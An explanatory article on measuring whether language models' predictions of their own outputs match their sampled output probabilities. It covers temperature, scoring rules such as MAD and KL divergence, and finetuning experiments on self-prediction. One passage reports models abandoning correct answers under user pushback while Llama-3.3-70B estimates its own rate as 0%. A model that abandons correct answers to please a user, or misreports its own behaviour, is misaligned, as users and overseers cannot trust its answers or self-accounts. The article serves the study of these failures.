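# Do Language Models' Hypothetical Self-Reports Match Their Actual Output Probabilities?

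## What a hypothetical self-report is compared with

A large language model turns a prompt into probabilities for what comes next, and a program draws the reply from those probabilities, so the same prompt can get different replies. A hypothetical self-report is a model's answer when asked what it would output if given a certain prompt. Researchers check the report by giving the model that prompt, usually many times, and counting how often each reply occurs.

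*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) gives an example in which a user asks a model for an animal, and the model outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. In a separate conversation, a user asks the same model what the second character of its answer would be if it were asked for an animal. The second character is "a" in "cat" and "bat" and "e" in "bear", so a report that matched the behaviour would give "a" 70% and "e" 30%. The request for an animal is the object-level prompt, which the model actually answers, and the question about the second character is the hypothetical question. The request has no single correct answer, but the report can still be right or wrong because it is compared with the model's own outputs.

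### The output distribution

Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the network computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives the version that most systems use, in which a setting called temperature, $T$, divides every score $z$ first:

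$$p_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the model's probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest token, until near zero the program picks it every time, and very high temperatures push all tokens towards equal chances. If each animal is a single token, the example comes out like this:

| Temperature | "cat" | "bear" | "bat" | second character "a" | second character "e" |
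|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 67% | 33% |

The probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, written $p(y \mid x)$, is defined only at a stated sampling temperature. If a report of 70% "a" is exact at temperature 1, it is more than ten points too low at 0.5. The correct self-report therefore depends on a setting that the model may have no way to detect.

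Some providers let users read token probabilities directly, in the form of log-probabilities. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, give the conversion: the probability is $e$ raised to the log-probability, so that −0.51 stands for 60%. Logarithms are convenient because most answers run to several tokens, and the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

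Here $y_t$ is the answer's token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Suppose the model writes "bear" as "b" followed by "ear", and "bat" as "b" followed by "at". Then "b" has probability 0.4, "ear" after "b" has 0.75, and the product is the same 30% as before. (Temperature acts on each step separately, so away from $T = 1$ the split matters. At 0.5 this two-step "bear" comes out at about 28%, where the single token had 20%.)

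Researchers can't always read all of a model's output probabilities directly. Toney-Wails and Wails found that OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and only along the sequence the model actually produced, so alternatives that branch off earlier are not visible. Researchers who cannot read the probabilities estimate them by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) uses this sampling method where token probabilities are unavailable, and notes that the frequencies are an unbiased estimate. The estimate can still be imprecise, especially for rare answers. In 20 samples, an answer with a true probability of 10% never appears about one time in eight.

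When a model writes out reasoning before it answers, its output distribution is the frequency of each answer across whole calls, and the log-probabilities at the end of a single reply estimate it poorly. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) treats each reasoning text as having its own distribution over final answers, and the frequencies across repeated calls as the average of those distributions. If 60% of the reasoning texts lead firmly to "cat", the token probability of "cat" at the end of any one of them may be close to 1, although the model outputs "cat" in only 60% of calls.

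### Why the question asks for a property

Binder and colleagues avoid the obvious hypothetical question, "What would you answer to this prompt?", because a model can get it right by ignoring everything before the embedded prompt. For example, if the embedded prompt is "name an animal", the model can simply name an animal. Its "report" is then another sample from its output distribution, so the match is guaranteed without any real self-report.

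They ask instead for a behaviour property, a simple fact about the answer: its second character, whether a number is even, whether the chosen option is the more wealth-seeking one. Naming an animal no longer answers the question. If $f$ is the function that extracts the property, the probability that the answer has the value $v$ is the sum over all answers that share it:

$$P(f(y) = v \mid x) = \sum_{y:\, f(y) = v} p(y \mid x)$$

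For "a", this is 60% plus 10%. The same sum applies whenever several strings count as one answer. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, use it to pool "heads" with "the coin landed on heads", but note that pooling is sometimes hard because it is unclear where a string like "probably heads" belongs. Second characters avoid this problem, which is one reason to use them.

Comparing only a property of the output loses information. A second model that output "bat" 60% of the time and "cat" 10% would have the same distribution over second characters, so a perfect report of 70% and 30% does not show that a model has the animals' probabilities right. Some properties provide almost no information. For example, none of the three animals starts with a vowel, so "no" is always the correct answer when a model is asked whether its output would start with one. A wrong report is also ambiguous,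 because a model that handles text as tokens may have good information about its likely answer and still get the spelling wrong.

### Implicit and stated reports

An experimenter can collect the 70/30 report in two ways. One is to ask for the second character a hundred times, getting a single letter each time, or to read the log-probabilities of "a" and "e". The resulting distribution of letters is an implicit report, because no single reply contains a probability. The other is to ask for the probabilities, and the model's answer, "a: 70%, e: 30%", is a stated report. A stated report can also be written in prose. *SelfReflect* (2025) evaluates summaries that should cover all the answers a model could give if sampled many times, and warns that a summary can have the right style but list arbitrary possibilities that the model would not produce.

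A model's implicit report can be accurate when its stated report is not, or the reverse. Suppose the true probabilities are 70% for "a" and 30% for "e", and a model always answers "a" to the hypothetical question but writes 70% and 30% when asked for probabilities. Its implicit report misses "e" completely, while its stated report is exact. This combination can be sensible, because always guessing "a" matches a random answer 70% of the time, while guessing "a" and "e" in their true proportions matches it only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Wagner and Abend argue more generally that a system instructed to predict should put all its probability on its best guess, so its token probabilities are the wrong place to look for its estimate of the odds. They were writing about events in the world, but the argument also applies to a model predicting its own output. An implicit report of 100% "a" may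 therefore come from a model with no information about "e", or from one that has the information and answers with its best guess.

In the opposite case, a model's answers split 70/30 between the letters across repeated questions, but it writes "a: 95%" when asked for a probability, since producing a calibrated figure in text is a separate skill.

Several experiments show that a model can describe a distribution but fail to sample from it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a target of 70% A and 30% B and asked for one draw per call. All 200 calls returned A. In a single call that asked for a description, the same model wrote 0.70 and 0.30. Raising the temperature could not fix the sampling. On some of their targets, the log-probabilities of the top two options were more than 14 apart. Jang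 and colleagues calculate that turning such a gap into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the provider allows at most 2.

Here GPT-4o was describing the target in its prompt, not its own output distribution, which was 100% A. If the question had been "how often would you answer A?", a reply of 70% would have been wrong by 30 points. The same confusion can arise with coin flips. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat each answered "heads" in all ten of Toney-Wails and Wails's runs, with an average token probability of at least 0.998, though both could explain the correct odds in conversation. If either model predicted an even split for its own coin flips, it would be describing a fair coin rather than its own outputs.

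The difference can also go in the opposite direction. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares models' distributions with those of human participants, and most general-purpose models came closer to the humans when they described the distribution than when the researchers sampled from them. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had named this pattern the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Centaur-70B, which *BehaviorBench* classes as a behaviour foundation model, ranked second on samples and last on descriptions. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), which concerns the opinions of social groups, the written and log-probability distributions disagreed even about the most likely answer on a large fraction of questions. All of these studies use a target outside the model, so none of them measures self-report, but they show that a good score on one form of report may not carry over to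 the other.

### Right about itself, wrong about the world

A self-report is self-calibrated if the probability it states for an answer equals how often the model gives that answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia says "Sydney" in 90% of samples and "Canberra" in 10%. If it reports a 90% probability of answering "Sydney", that report is perfectly self-calibrated, even though 90% of the model's answers are wrong. Calibration in the more familiar sense requires that, across many questions, the answers a model holds with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time.

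Older research on asking models whether they know an answer compares their self-reports with the correctness of their answers. This work goes back largely to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The paper defines two quantities. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to an answer it has already proposed being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, judged before it proposes an answer. The ground truth for P(IK) is the fraction of the model's answers sampled at temperature 1 that are correct.

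P(IK) is partly a self-report, since models differ in which questions they can answer correctly. For the Australia question, its correct value is 10%. To reach it, a model has to predict that it would mostly answer "Sydney" and also recognize that "Sydney" is wrong, but a model that could recognize this would probably not have answered "Sydney" in the first place. A model that treats "Sydney" as correct could predict its own words exactly and still put P(IK) at 90%. Binder and colleagues separate the two kinds of property on this basis, since a model can work out the second character from its answer alone, while correctness depends on an outside fact. Kadavath and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that a model might score well on P(IK) because it has learned how hard questions are in general.

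Correctness depends on an outside fact, the accepted answer, but the hypothetical question can supply that fact. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes the accepted answer in the question and asks how likely the model's own answer is to agree with it. In one case, from a question set about social stereotypes, the accepted answer was A and all five samples chose B, so the observed accuracy was zero. Because the question gave A as the accepted answer, correctness was an ordinary property of the model's behaviour, namely whether it answered A.

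Even a model's answer to "Do you know the answer?" can fail to match whether it answers correctly when asked directly. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite when asked which coal is brown and fibrous, but said it did not know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?"

### Likeliest answers, unchosen answers and changed prompts

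Experiments on self-report also differ in how much of its behaviour a model has to predict. The easiest target is the most likely answer. At a temperature near zero, the model outputs "cat", so the right reply to the hypothetical question is "a", and the probability of "bear" doesn't matter. But the most likely answer may not have the most likely property. If the probabilities at temperature 1 were 40% "cat", 35% "bear" and 25% "bat", the most likely answer would start with "c", but the most likely first letter would be "b", at 60%. A process that finds only the most likely answer and takes its first letter would get this wrong.

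Predicting the unchosen answers means getting the 30% for "e" right. This is a harder test, because a record of the model's temperature-zero outputs contains only "cat" and doesn't show how likely "bear" was. Binder and colleagues tested this by checking the second and third most likely behaviours as well as the first.

A hypothetical question can also change the prompt, for example by asking whether the model would still answer "cat" if the user objected, "Are you sure?" The self-report is then compared with $p(y \mid x')$, where $x'$ is a new prompt that includes the objection. Knowing $p(y \mid x)$ exactly is not enough to determine this distribution. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often models abandon correct answers to exam questions after this sort of pushback, with a separate rate for each subject. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, estimated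 its own rate at 0% for every subject, although the measured rate varied between subjects.

Such a rate also differs from an output distribution because it pools many prompts. A model that abandons 20% of its correct answers might abandon each one with probability 0.2, or it might always abandon the same fifth of them and never the rest. A report of "20%" fits both cases and doesn't identify the questions on which the model is more likely to abandon its answer.

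## How the match is scored

An experiment on self-report produces two distributions for every prompt, one from the model's answers and one from its reports about those answers. Researchers need a score that reduces hundreds of these pairs to a single number. Every score discards some information, and the same model can look accurate on one score and inaccurate on another.

### Mean absolute deviation

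Binder and colleagues use mean absolute deviation (MAD), the average gap between the probability of a behaviour and the probability that the self-report gives it. They calculated it on 1,000 prompts that they had kept out of training. Invented counts for the request to name an animal show how the procedure works:

1. Sample the model 20 times on the object-level prompt and 20 times on the hypothetical question, both at temperature 1. Suppose the answers are 12 "cat", 6 "bear" and 2 "bat", and the reports are 13 "a" and 7 "e".
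2. Group the answers by behaviour property and add up their probabilities. As before, this gives 70% "a" and 30% "e", against reports of 65% and 35%.
3. Treat each letter on each prompt as a separate entry, and sort the entries into bins by their object-level probability. This "a" joins every other behaviour with a probability near 70%, whichever prompt it came from.
4. Within each bin, take the average object-level probability and the average reported probability, and find the absolute difference.
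5. Average these differences across the bins.

If $\bar p_k$ is the average object-level probability in bin $k$, $\bar q_k$ is the average reported probability and there are $K$ bins, the score is

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |\bar p_k - \bar q_k|$$

A score of zero is best. Binder and colleagues call their bins "equal-sized", which could mean equal widths or equal numbers of entries. The choice can matter because each bin has the same weight, so with equal widths, a bin of five entries would count as much as a bin of five hundred.

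### Binning by behaviour or by report

Binder and colleagues adapted MAD from earlier research on confidence. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state how confident it was in its answers to arithmetic questions. They sorted the answers by stated confidence into bins with equal numbers of answers, then compared each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. Binder and colleagues sort by the model's behaviour instead of its report, which can change the result completely.

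Suppose that "a" has a probability of 90% on half the prompts and 10% on the rest, and that a model reports 50% every time. Sorting the "a" entries by reported probability puts them all in one bin, where the average report and the average actual probability are both 50%. The MAD is therefore zero, even though the reports contain no information about which prompts make "a" likely. Sorting by actual probability instead puts the entries in two bins, each with a gap of 40 percentage points, so the MAD is 40.

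Lin and colleagues' results show that an uninformative report can score well when questions are binned by reported probability. On multiplication and division, a baseline that gave every question the same probability had a MAD of 8.5 points, while the trained model's written percentages had a MAD of 19.0. Their mean squared errors were almost equal, at 15.3 and 15.5, because that score compares each probability with the result on its own question.

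A different weakness of binning by behaviour is that errors can cancel within a bin. Suppose "a" has a probability of 70% on two prompts, and the model reports 100% for one and 40% for the other. Both entries go into the same bin, where the average report is 70% and the gap is zero. Binning by report would put them in separate bins, each with a gap of 30 points. Each method can therefore miss an error that the other detects.

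Psychologists had the same problem when studying human judgement. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, note that people generally look underconfident when researchers analyse their judgements as a function of the objective probability. Research on calibration often finds overconfidence instead. Random error can explain part of both findings, because adding noise to accurate judgements can reproduce the usual patterns. So if a model's reports seem too close to 50% in a plot binned by behaviour, they may be noisy without any systematic tendency to hedge.

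### Distances for single prompts

Cancellation between prompts is impossible if the researcher compares the two distributions on each prompt first and averages afterwards. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue for this approach in a similar setting, where human annotators disagree about how to label a sentence pair and a classifier should reproduce the split in their votes. Their strictest measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

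$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|$$

Here $p$ is the actual distribution and $q$ is the report. The distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to the same set of answers.

The other common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

It measures how much more surprising the answers are, on average, to someone who relies on the report than to someone who has the true probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For an actual distribution of (0.9, 0.1) and a report of (0.8, 0.2), the sum is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), which is 0.106 − 0.069, or about 0.037 nats. The two measures rank some reports on the same behaviour differently:

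| Report, when the behaviour is (0.9, 0.1) | Total variation | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.037 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.368 |
| (1.0, 0.0) | 0.1 | infinite |

Total variation gives the second and fourth reports the same score. KL divergence is infinite, the worst possible score, for any report that assigns zero probability to an answer the model sometimes produces. This makes KL more sensitive to answers the model seldom chooses, but awkward to use with implicit reports built from samples. If all 20 replies to the hypothetical question are "a", the estimated probability of "e" is zero and the divergence is infinite. Researchers can avoid this by adding a small number to every count, but that number then largely determines the score. For the behaviour in the table, adding 1 to each count gives a divergence of about 0.03, while adding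 0.01 gives about 0.44.

Baan and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature of the output probabilities of RoBERTa, a text classifier, improved a binned score much more than a per-item distance. The binned score was expected calibration error, which compares the model's confidence in its top label with how often that label matches the annotators' majority. It fell from 0.14 to 0.03. The average total variation distance from the annotators' votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer items had a near-perfect match than before.

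They also scored an imaginary classifier that reproduced the votes exactly. Its calibration error was 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's, because its top label always agreed with the majority while its confidence was usually well below 100%. A self-report could be penalized unfairly in the same way. A model that gives "a" a 70% probability at temperature 1 might correctly report 70%, but checking that report against its temperature-zero output, which is always "a", would make it look 30 points underconfident.

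Total variation also needs a reasonable estimate of the whole distribution for each prompt. With only one sampled answer per prompt, a model that outputs "a" 70% of the time would get its best expected score by reporting 100%. Squared error avoids this problem because its expected value is lowest at the true 70%. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Lin and colleagues point out that MAD is not a proper scoring rule.

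### Sampling noise

Per-prompt measures are demanding in practice. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes matching human disagreement item by item as a stricter standard than averaged calibration, and one that requires many annotations per item. For language models, the equivalent requirement is many samples per prompt. If the true probability is $p$ and the researcher draws $n$ samples, the standard error of the estimate is

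$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When the true probability is 50%, an estimate from 20 samples, the number Binder and colleagues drew for each prompt, has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Reducing that error to one point would take 2,500 samples per prompt.

Sampling noise inflates the estimated total variation distance. Suppose a model's behaviour and its implicit report are both exactly 50/50, and the researcher draws 20 samples of each. The true distance is zero, but the two estimates will usually differ by chance, by an average of about 0.125. Averaging over more prompts does not remove this error, because distances are never negative and so the errors cannot cancel.

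MAD is less affected by noise in the reports, since averaging within a bin removes most of it. But noise in the behaviour affects which bin an entry goes into. If every prompt has a true probability of 50% and every report is 50%, some prompts will still produce "a" in 13 of 20 samples. The researcher puts these in a bin near 65%, where the average report is 50%, and records a gap of 15 points. Other prompts fall below 50% by chance, which produces errors in the opposite direction. A plot of reports against behaviour is then flat at 50%, although every report is correct.

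The size of this effect depends on the prompts. With narrow bins that hold equal numbers of entries, a perfect reporter's MAD would be about 9 points in the example above, about 2.4 points if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and zero if the model always gave the same answer to each prompt. These figures are illustrative calculations, and Binder and colleagues do not report a minimum of this kind. A MAD of 9 could therefore reflect a perfect self-report on one set of prompts and real errors on another.

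Rare answers cause a related problem. An answer with a true probability of 2% appears at least once in 20 samples about a third of the time. Its estimated probability is then at least 5%, so an accurate report of 2% looks too low. The rest of the time, the procedure may leave the answer out entirely because there is no sample of it to group.

One remedy is to use separate samples for sorting and measuring. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies the closely related problem of estimating how often a model gives its most common answer. If a researcher picks the most frequent answer in a set of samples and uses its frequency in the same set, the estimate is too high on average. For example, if two answers each have a true probability of 50%, the more frequent one in 20 samples has an average frequency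 of about 59%. Wang and colleagues instead pick the answer from one block of samples and measure its frequency in another. This gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen answer's probability, but because the first block sometimes picks the wrong answer, it slightly underestimates the top probability on average.

The same method would work for MAD. A researcher could use ten of the 20 samples to assign each entry to a bin and the other ten to calculate the bin's average behaviour. In the example where everything is 50%, a bin that averaged 65% in the first ten samples would average about 50% in the second ten, so the false gap would disappear.

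Log-probabilities remove sampling noise, but limited access to them creates a different error. When a provider shows only the 20 most likely tokens, Toney-Wails and Wails put the remaining probability into a single category called "other", so the total is one. Merging tokens this way can hide differences between two distributions but can't create them, so the measured total variation or KL divergence is a lower bound on the true value if both distributions use the same categories. The missing tokens also mean that the probability of a given second character is only known to within a range. If the visible tokens account for 95% of the probability and those with "a" as their second character add up to 68%, the true figure for "a" is between 68% and 73%.

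### The best score a perfect predictor could reach

Because the data are noisy, researchers need to know the noise ceiling, which is the score a perfect predictor would get on the same data. Baan and colleagues estimated it by drawing 20 of the 100 human votes on each item and treating them as a classifier's prediction. Two of these simulated classifiers had almost identical distributions of errors, while RoBERTa's errors were often much larger, so sampling noise could not explain most of RoBERTa's mismatch with the human votes. For self-reports, a researcher could sample a second batch of 20 answers to the object-level prompt and score it as if it were the report.

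Blandfort and Pawar's main score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates of a behaviour across conditions, such as how often a model abandons correct answers in each exam subject. Because the measurements are noisy, they also calculate a ceiling, the correlation a perfect prediction would be expected to reach. They treat each measured rate as the true one and simulate the measurement twice. The average correlation between the two simulated sets, over 300 pairs, estimates how reliable the measurements are. The ceiling is the square root of this reliability, because both simulated sets contain noise and a perfect prediction would not. They exclude any combination of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 0.71.

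This procedure probably sets the ceiling too high, because the simulation treats noise in the measured rates as real variation between conditions. Even if all the true rates were identical, the measured rates would differ by chance, and the simulated sets could correlate at around 0.5. This is an inference from the method, not a result in the paper, but it suggests a combination near the cutoff may have little real variation to predict.

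### Correlation, absolute error and bias

Blandfort and Pawar also report the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between predicted and measured rates, and the signed bias, which is the average gap with its plus or minus sign kept. A negative bias means that the model understates the behaviour. An invented case with measured rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in three conditions shows why one of these scores is not enough:

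| Predicted rates | Correlation | Mean absolute error | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 60%, 70% | 1 | 40 points | +40 points |
| 20%, 20%, 20% | undefined | 6.7 points | 0 |
| 30%, 20%, 10% | −1 | 13.3 points | 0 |

The first prediction ranks the conditions correctly but is 40 points too high for every condition, an error the correlation does not reflect. The second has the smallest absolute error of the three but does not indicate which condition has the highest rate. The third ranks the conditions in reverse order, but its signed bias is zero.

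Blandfort and Pawar give constant predictions a correlation score of zero. This is reasonable when the behaviour varies, but in nine combinations the model never showed the behaviour in any test condition. They excluded these combinations because there was no ranking to predict, so a model that correctly predicted 0% would have received no credit in the main score.

The choice of correlation also reflects how Blandfort and Pawar collected the data. They had models make predictions at temperature 0 but measured behaviour with repeated samples. They acknowledge that this mismatch can shift the predicted levels, but argue that it matters little when the score compares rankings. The test sets have only 7 to 33 conditions per evaluation, so any single correlation is imprecise, and Blandfort and Pawar average across models and evaluations.

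### Baselines, refusals and grouped answers

A self-report can also score well because the behaviour is easy to guess. Binder and colleagues therefore compare its accuracy with a baseline that always gives the most common response for that type of question. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always answering "even" is right 80% of the time. They count a self-report as a failure if it is no more accurate than this baseline. For distributions, the equivalent baseline would report the average distribution over all prompts of the same type. In the earlier example with probabilities of 90% and 10%, it would report 50% for every prompt. Finetuning can change how predictable a model is, so each version of a model needs its own baseline.

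Refusals can lower a model's score without showing that its predictions are wrong. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, untrained models gave unusable answers to about half of the hypothetical questions, either refusing or using the wrong format, such as a whole word when asked for one character. When calculating accuracy, Binder and colleagues exclude a prompt if the object-level answer is unusable, but count an unusable self-report as wrong so that a model cannot raise its score by declining selected questions. Under this rule, a model that answers half the questions and gets 60% of those right has an accuracy of 30%. Part of any improvement after training may therefore come from the model answering more often.

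When the score compares distributions, the result can depend on how refusals are treated. Suppose the behaviour is 70% "a" and 30% "e", and the replies to the hypothetical question are 35% "a", 15% "e" and 50% refusals. If refusals count as a separate category, the total variation distance is 0.5. If the researcher removes them and rescales the rest to 100%, the distance is zero. The second figure measures how closely the usable reports match the behaviour, but it should appear alongside the refusal rate so that readers can tell if it is based on very few replies.

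For free-text answers, the researcher also has to decide which strings count as the same answer. Wang and colleagues use a language model as a judge to group each question's answers by meaning, then treat the frequency of each group as its probability. This works without log-probabilities or multiple-choice options, but the score depends on how finely the judge divides the answers. Suppose a model outputs "bear" 20% of the time and "brown bear" 10% of the time, and reports a 30% chance of naming a bear. The report is exact if the judge groups the two answers together, and ten percentage points too high if it separates them.

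## Models trained to predict their own answers

Much of the later research on self-prediction cites experiments that Binder and colleagues released as a preprint in October 2024 and presented the next year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They finetuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which means they trained these models further on new examples. Newer models have since replaced all four. The preprint and the conference version give the same calibration figures.

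### The training examples

The researchers built each training example from the model's own answer, at temperature 0, to an object-level prompt such as a request for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If the model answered "Togo", they wrote a hypothetical question that quoted the request but not the answer, and asked for the second character of the response. The correct reply was "o", and finetuning made the model more likely to give that reply.

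Binder and colleagues trained on about 30,000 of these examples. They went through the data only once, to reduce the risk that a model would memorize it, and left out prompts that the model had refused to answer. Six datasets supplied the training examples, and six others supplied the test questions. Most of the test datasets closely resemble a training dataset:

| Type of prompt | Training datasets | Held-out datasets |
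|---|---|---|
| Continue a list | Countries, colours | Animals, English words |
| Complete a sentence | Wikipedia | Stories |
| Choose between two courses of action | Wealth-seeking, power-seeking | Short-term reward, survival instinct |
| Answer an exam question | ARC (science) | MMLU (many subjects) |

The models were trained and tested on the same behaviour properties. These included the first, second or third character or word of the response, whether it started with a vowel, whether a number was even, whether the choice fitted a described stance such as wealth-seeking, and whether the chosen option was one of a given pair, such as A or C. For example, a model trained to predict the second character of the next country it would name was tested on the second character of the next animal. Success shows that the skill transfers to new subject matter, but the tests did not cover new kinds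 of question.

The models had to answer hypothetical questions without writing out any reasoning. A model that could reason in text might write "lion" and then read the "i" from its own words. Otherwise, it has to choose an answer and find the letter within a single forward pass (one run of the network, which produces one token). Binder and colleagues chose this design because they considered it a stricter test and thought that basic self-prediction should not depend on written reasoning.

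### Accuracy before and after training

Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own temperature-zero behaviour on the held-out datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. Before training, only GPT-4o did better than always guessing the most common response, and only slightly.

These averages combine easy and hard questions. A yes-or-no question gives a guesser a good chance of being right, while a question about the third word of a sentence has thousands of possible answers. The gains also varied widely:

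| Property | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Llama 70B before | Llama 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5% | 63.2% | 28.4% | 67.3% |
| Third word | 7.4% | 8.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| Second character | 19.0% | 49.8% | 19.1% | 47.6% |
| Even or odd | 40.4% | 60.7% | 57.7% | 63.2% |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% | 74.4% | 51.2% | 64.0% |
| Ethical stance | 78.0% | 86.8% | 60.4% | 72.7% |
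| Among given options | 77.5% | 92.3% | 84.6% | 89.3% |

Part of the improvement probably comes from models learning to give usable replies. About half of the untrained models' replies were unusable and counted as wrong, while the trained models gave usable replies to most questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy at predicting the first word of its response rose from 3.5% to 45.6%, and the low starting figure suggests that most of its replies were unusable before training. Unusable replies cannot explain all of the improvement, though. GPT-4o improved on the ethical-stance questions even though it was already right on 78.0% of them, and so must have given usable replies to at least that many. Training also made GPT-3.5 worse at predicting whether its number would be even, with accuracy falling from 60.4% to 45.9%.

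The size of the gain is therefore a poor measure of how much the models learned about themselves. Binder and colleagues compared each model with a second model trained on the same records of the first model's behaviour, to separate self-prediction from practice with the format. Three of the four models predicted their own behaviour clearly better than the second model predicted it. The calibration experiment used the same comparison.

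### The calibration experiment

Accuracy at temperature 0 depends only on the most likely answer. To test whether the models' reports also matched their probabilities, Binder and colleagues sampled 20 responses at temperature 1 to each of 1,000 prompts kept out of training. They did the same with the matching hypothetical questions, then calculated the MAD between the two sets of frequencies. In the main test, the prompts asked for the next animal in a list, and the hypothetical questions asked for the second character of the response the model would give.

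Self-prediction training reduced Llama 70B's MAD from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama's behaviour, had a MAD of 21.3 points, barely better than Llama's before self-prediction training.

Comparing 8.7 with 21.3 is more informative than comparing it with the untrained model's 23.0, which refusals may have affected. The two finetuned models rarely refused. Counting refusals in the total can make even accurate usable replies look badly wrong. Binder and colleagues do not say how their MAD calculation handles refusals, so the size of this effect is unclear.

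Finetuning also changes the behaviour the model has to predict. The training labels came from Llama before finetuning, but the self-trained model had to predict its own behaviour after finetuning, which was slightly different. If the new behaviour were more predictable, the score could improve without better self-prediction. Binder and colleagues checked for this by resampling their test prompts so that behaviour before and after finetuning was about equally varied, but they report the result as accuracy rather than a corrected MAD, and for a different experiment, in which they changed a model's behaviour with further finetuning. The comparison with the cross-trained model also avoids this problem, since that model was trained on the finetuned Llama's behaviour and had to predict that same behaviour.

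Binder and colleagues repeated the measurement for three other properties and for GPT-4o, with Llama 70B as GPT-4o's cross-predictor. Lower scores are better:

| Model and property | Untrained | Cross-prediction | Self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, first word | 23.4 | 24.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama 70B, second character | 23.0 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
| Llama 70B, ethical stance | 24.8 | 19.5 | 25.3 |
| Llama 70B, among options | 14.0 | 17.0 | 12.9 |
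| GPT-4o, first word | 20.6 | 22.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o, second character | 18.3 | 20.9 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o, ethical stance | 45.6 | 42.4 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o, among options | 26.4 | 18.0 | 11.9 |

GPT-4o had the lowest MAD after self-prediction training for all four properties. For Llama, the advantage is clear only for the first word and the second character. The trained Llama was only about one point better than the untrained version at predicting whether its choice fell among given options. It was slightly worse than the untrained version at predicting its ethical stance, which GPT-4o predicted better than Llama did. A MAD of 25.3 is poor for a yes-or-no property, because a model that reported 50% every time would have a MAD of 25 if the bins covered the range from 0 to 100% evenly.

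The scores for untrained GPT-4o on ethical stance are hard to interpret. Its 78.0% accuracy on that property should rule out a MAD as high as 45.6 if both figures were calculated from similar questions, with refusals handled the same way. The gap between 45.6 and 6.9 may therefore overstate the effect of training.

The scores for the first word are the best in the table for both models, but they are weaker evidence of self-report than they appear. When the answer is a single word, its first word is the whole answer, so a model can just name an animal, which is the shortcut that behaviour properties are supposed to prevent. Its reports would then differ from its behaviour only because of sampling noise, which could explain Llama's MAD of 3.1. Reporting the second character requires an extra step, so the score of 8.7 is the more useful result, even though it is worse.

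### Why the researchers did not expect this

The models had trained only on temperature-zero answers, which contain no probabilities for the alternatives. In the earlier example of "cat", "bear" and "bat", the training label would be "a". A model that learned this target perfectly would reply "a" every time, so its report would be wrong by 30 points for both "a" and "e". Binder and colleagues therefore called the level of calibration surprising, particularly since the test prompts came from datasets the models had not trained on.

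They took this as evidence that the models used information about themselves that was missing from the training examples. They proposed that a model internally works out its possible answers and takes the property from those, so the probabilities carry over.

Imperfect learning could produce some of the same pattern. Finetuning rewards a model for giving a high probability to the correct letter. If the model can't reliably predict whether its temperature-zero answer will be "cat" or "bear", it does best by dividing its probability between "a" and "e". It will usually be less certain when the two answers are nearly tied than when one is much more likely. Its reports would then be more evenly split on the prompts where its behaviour is more evenly split, even if it were only predicting its most likely answer.

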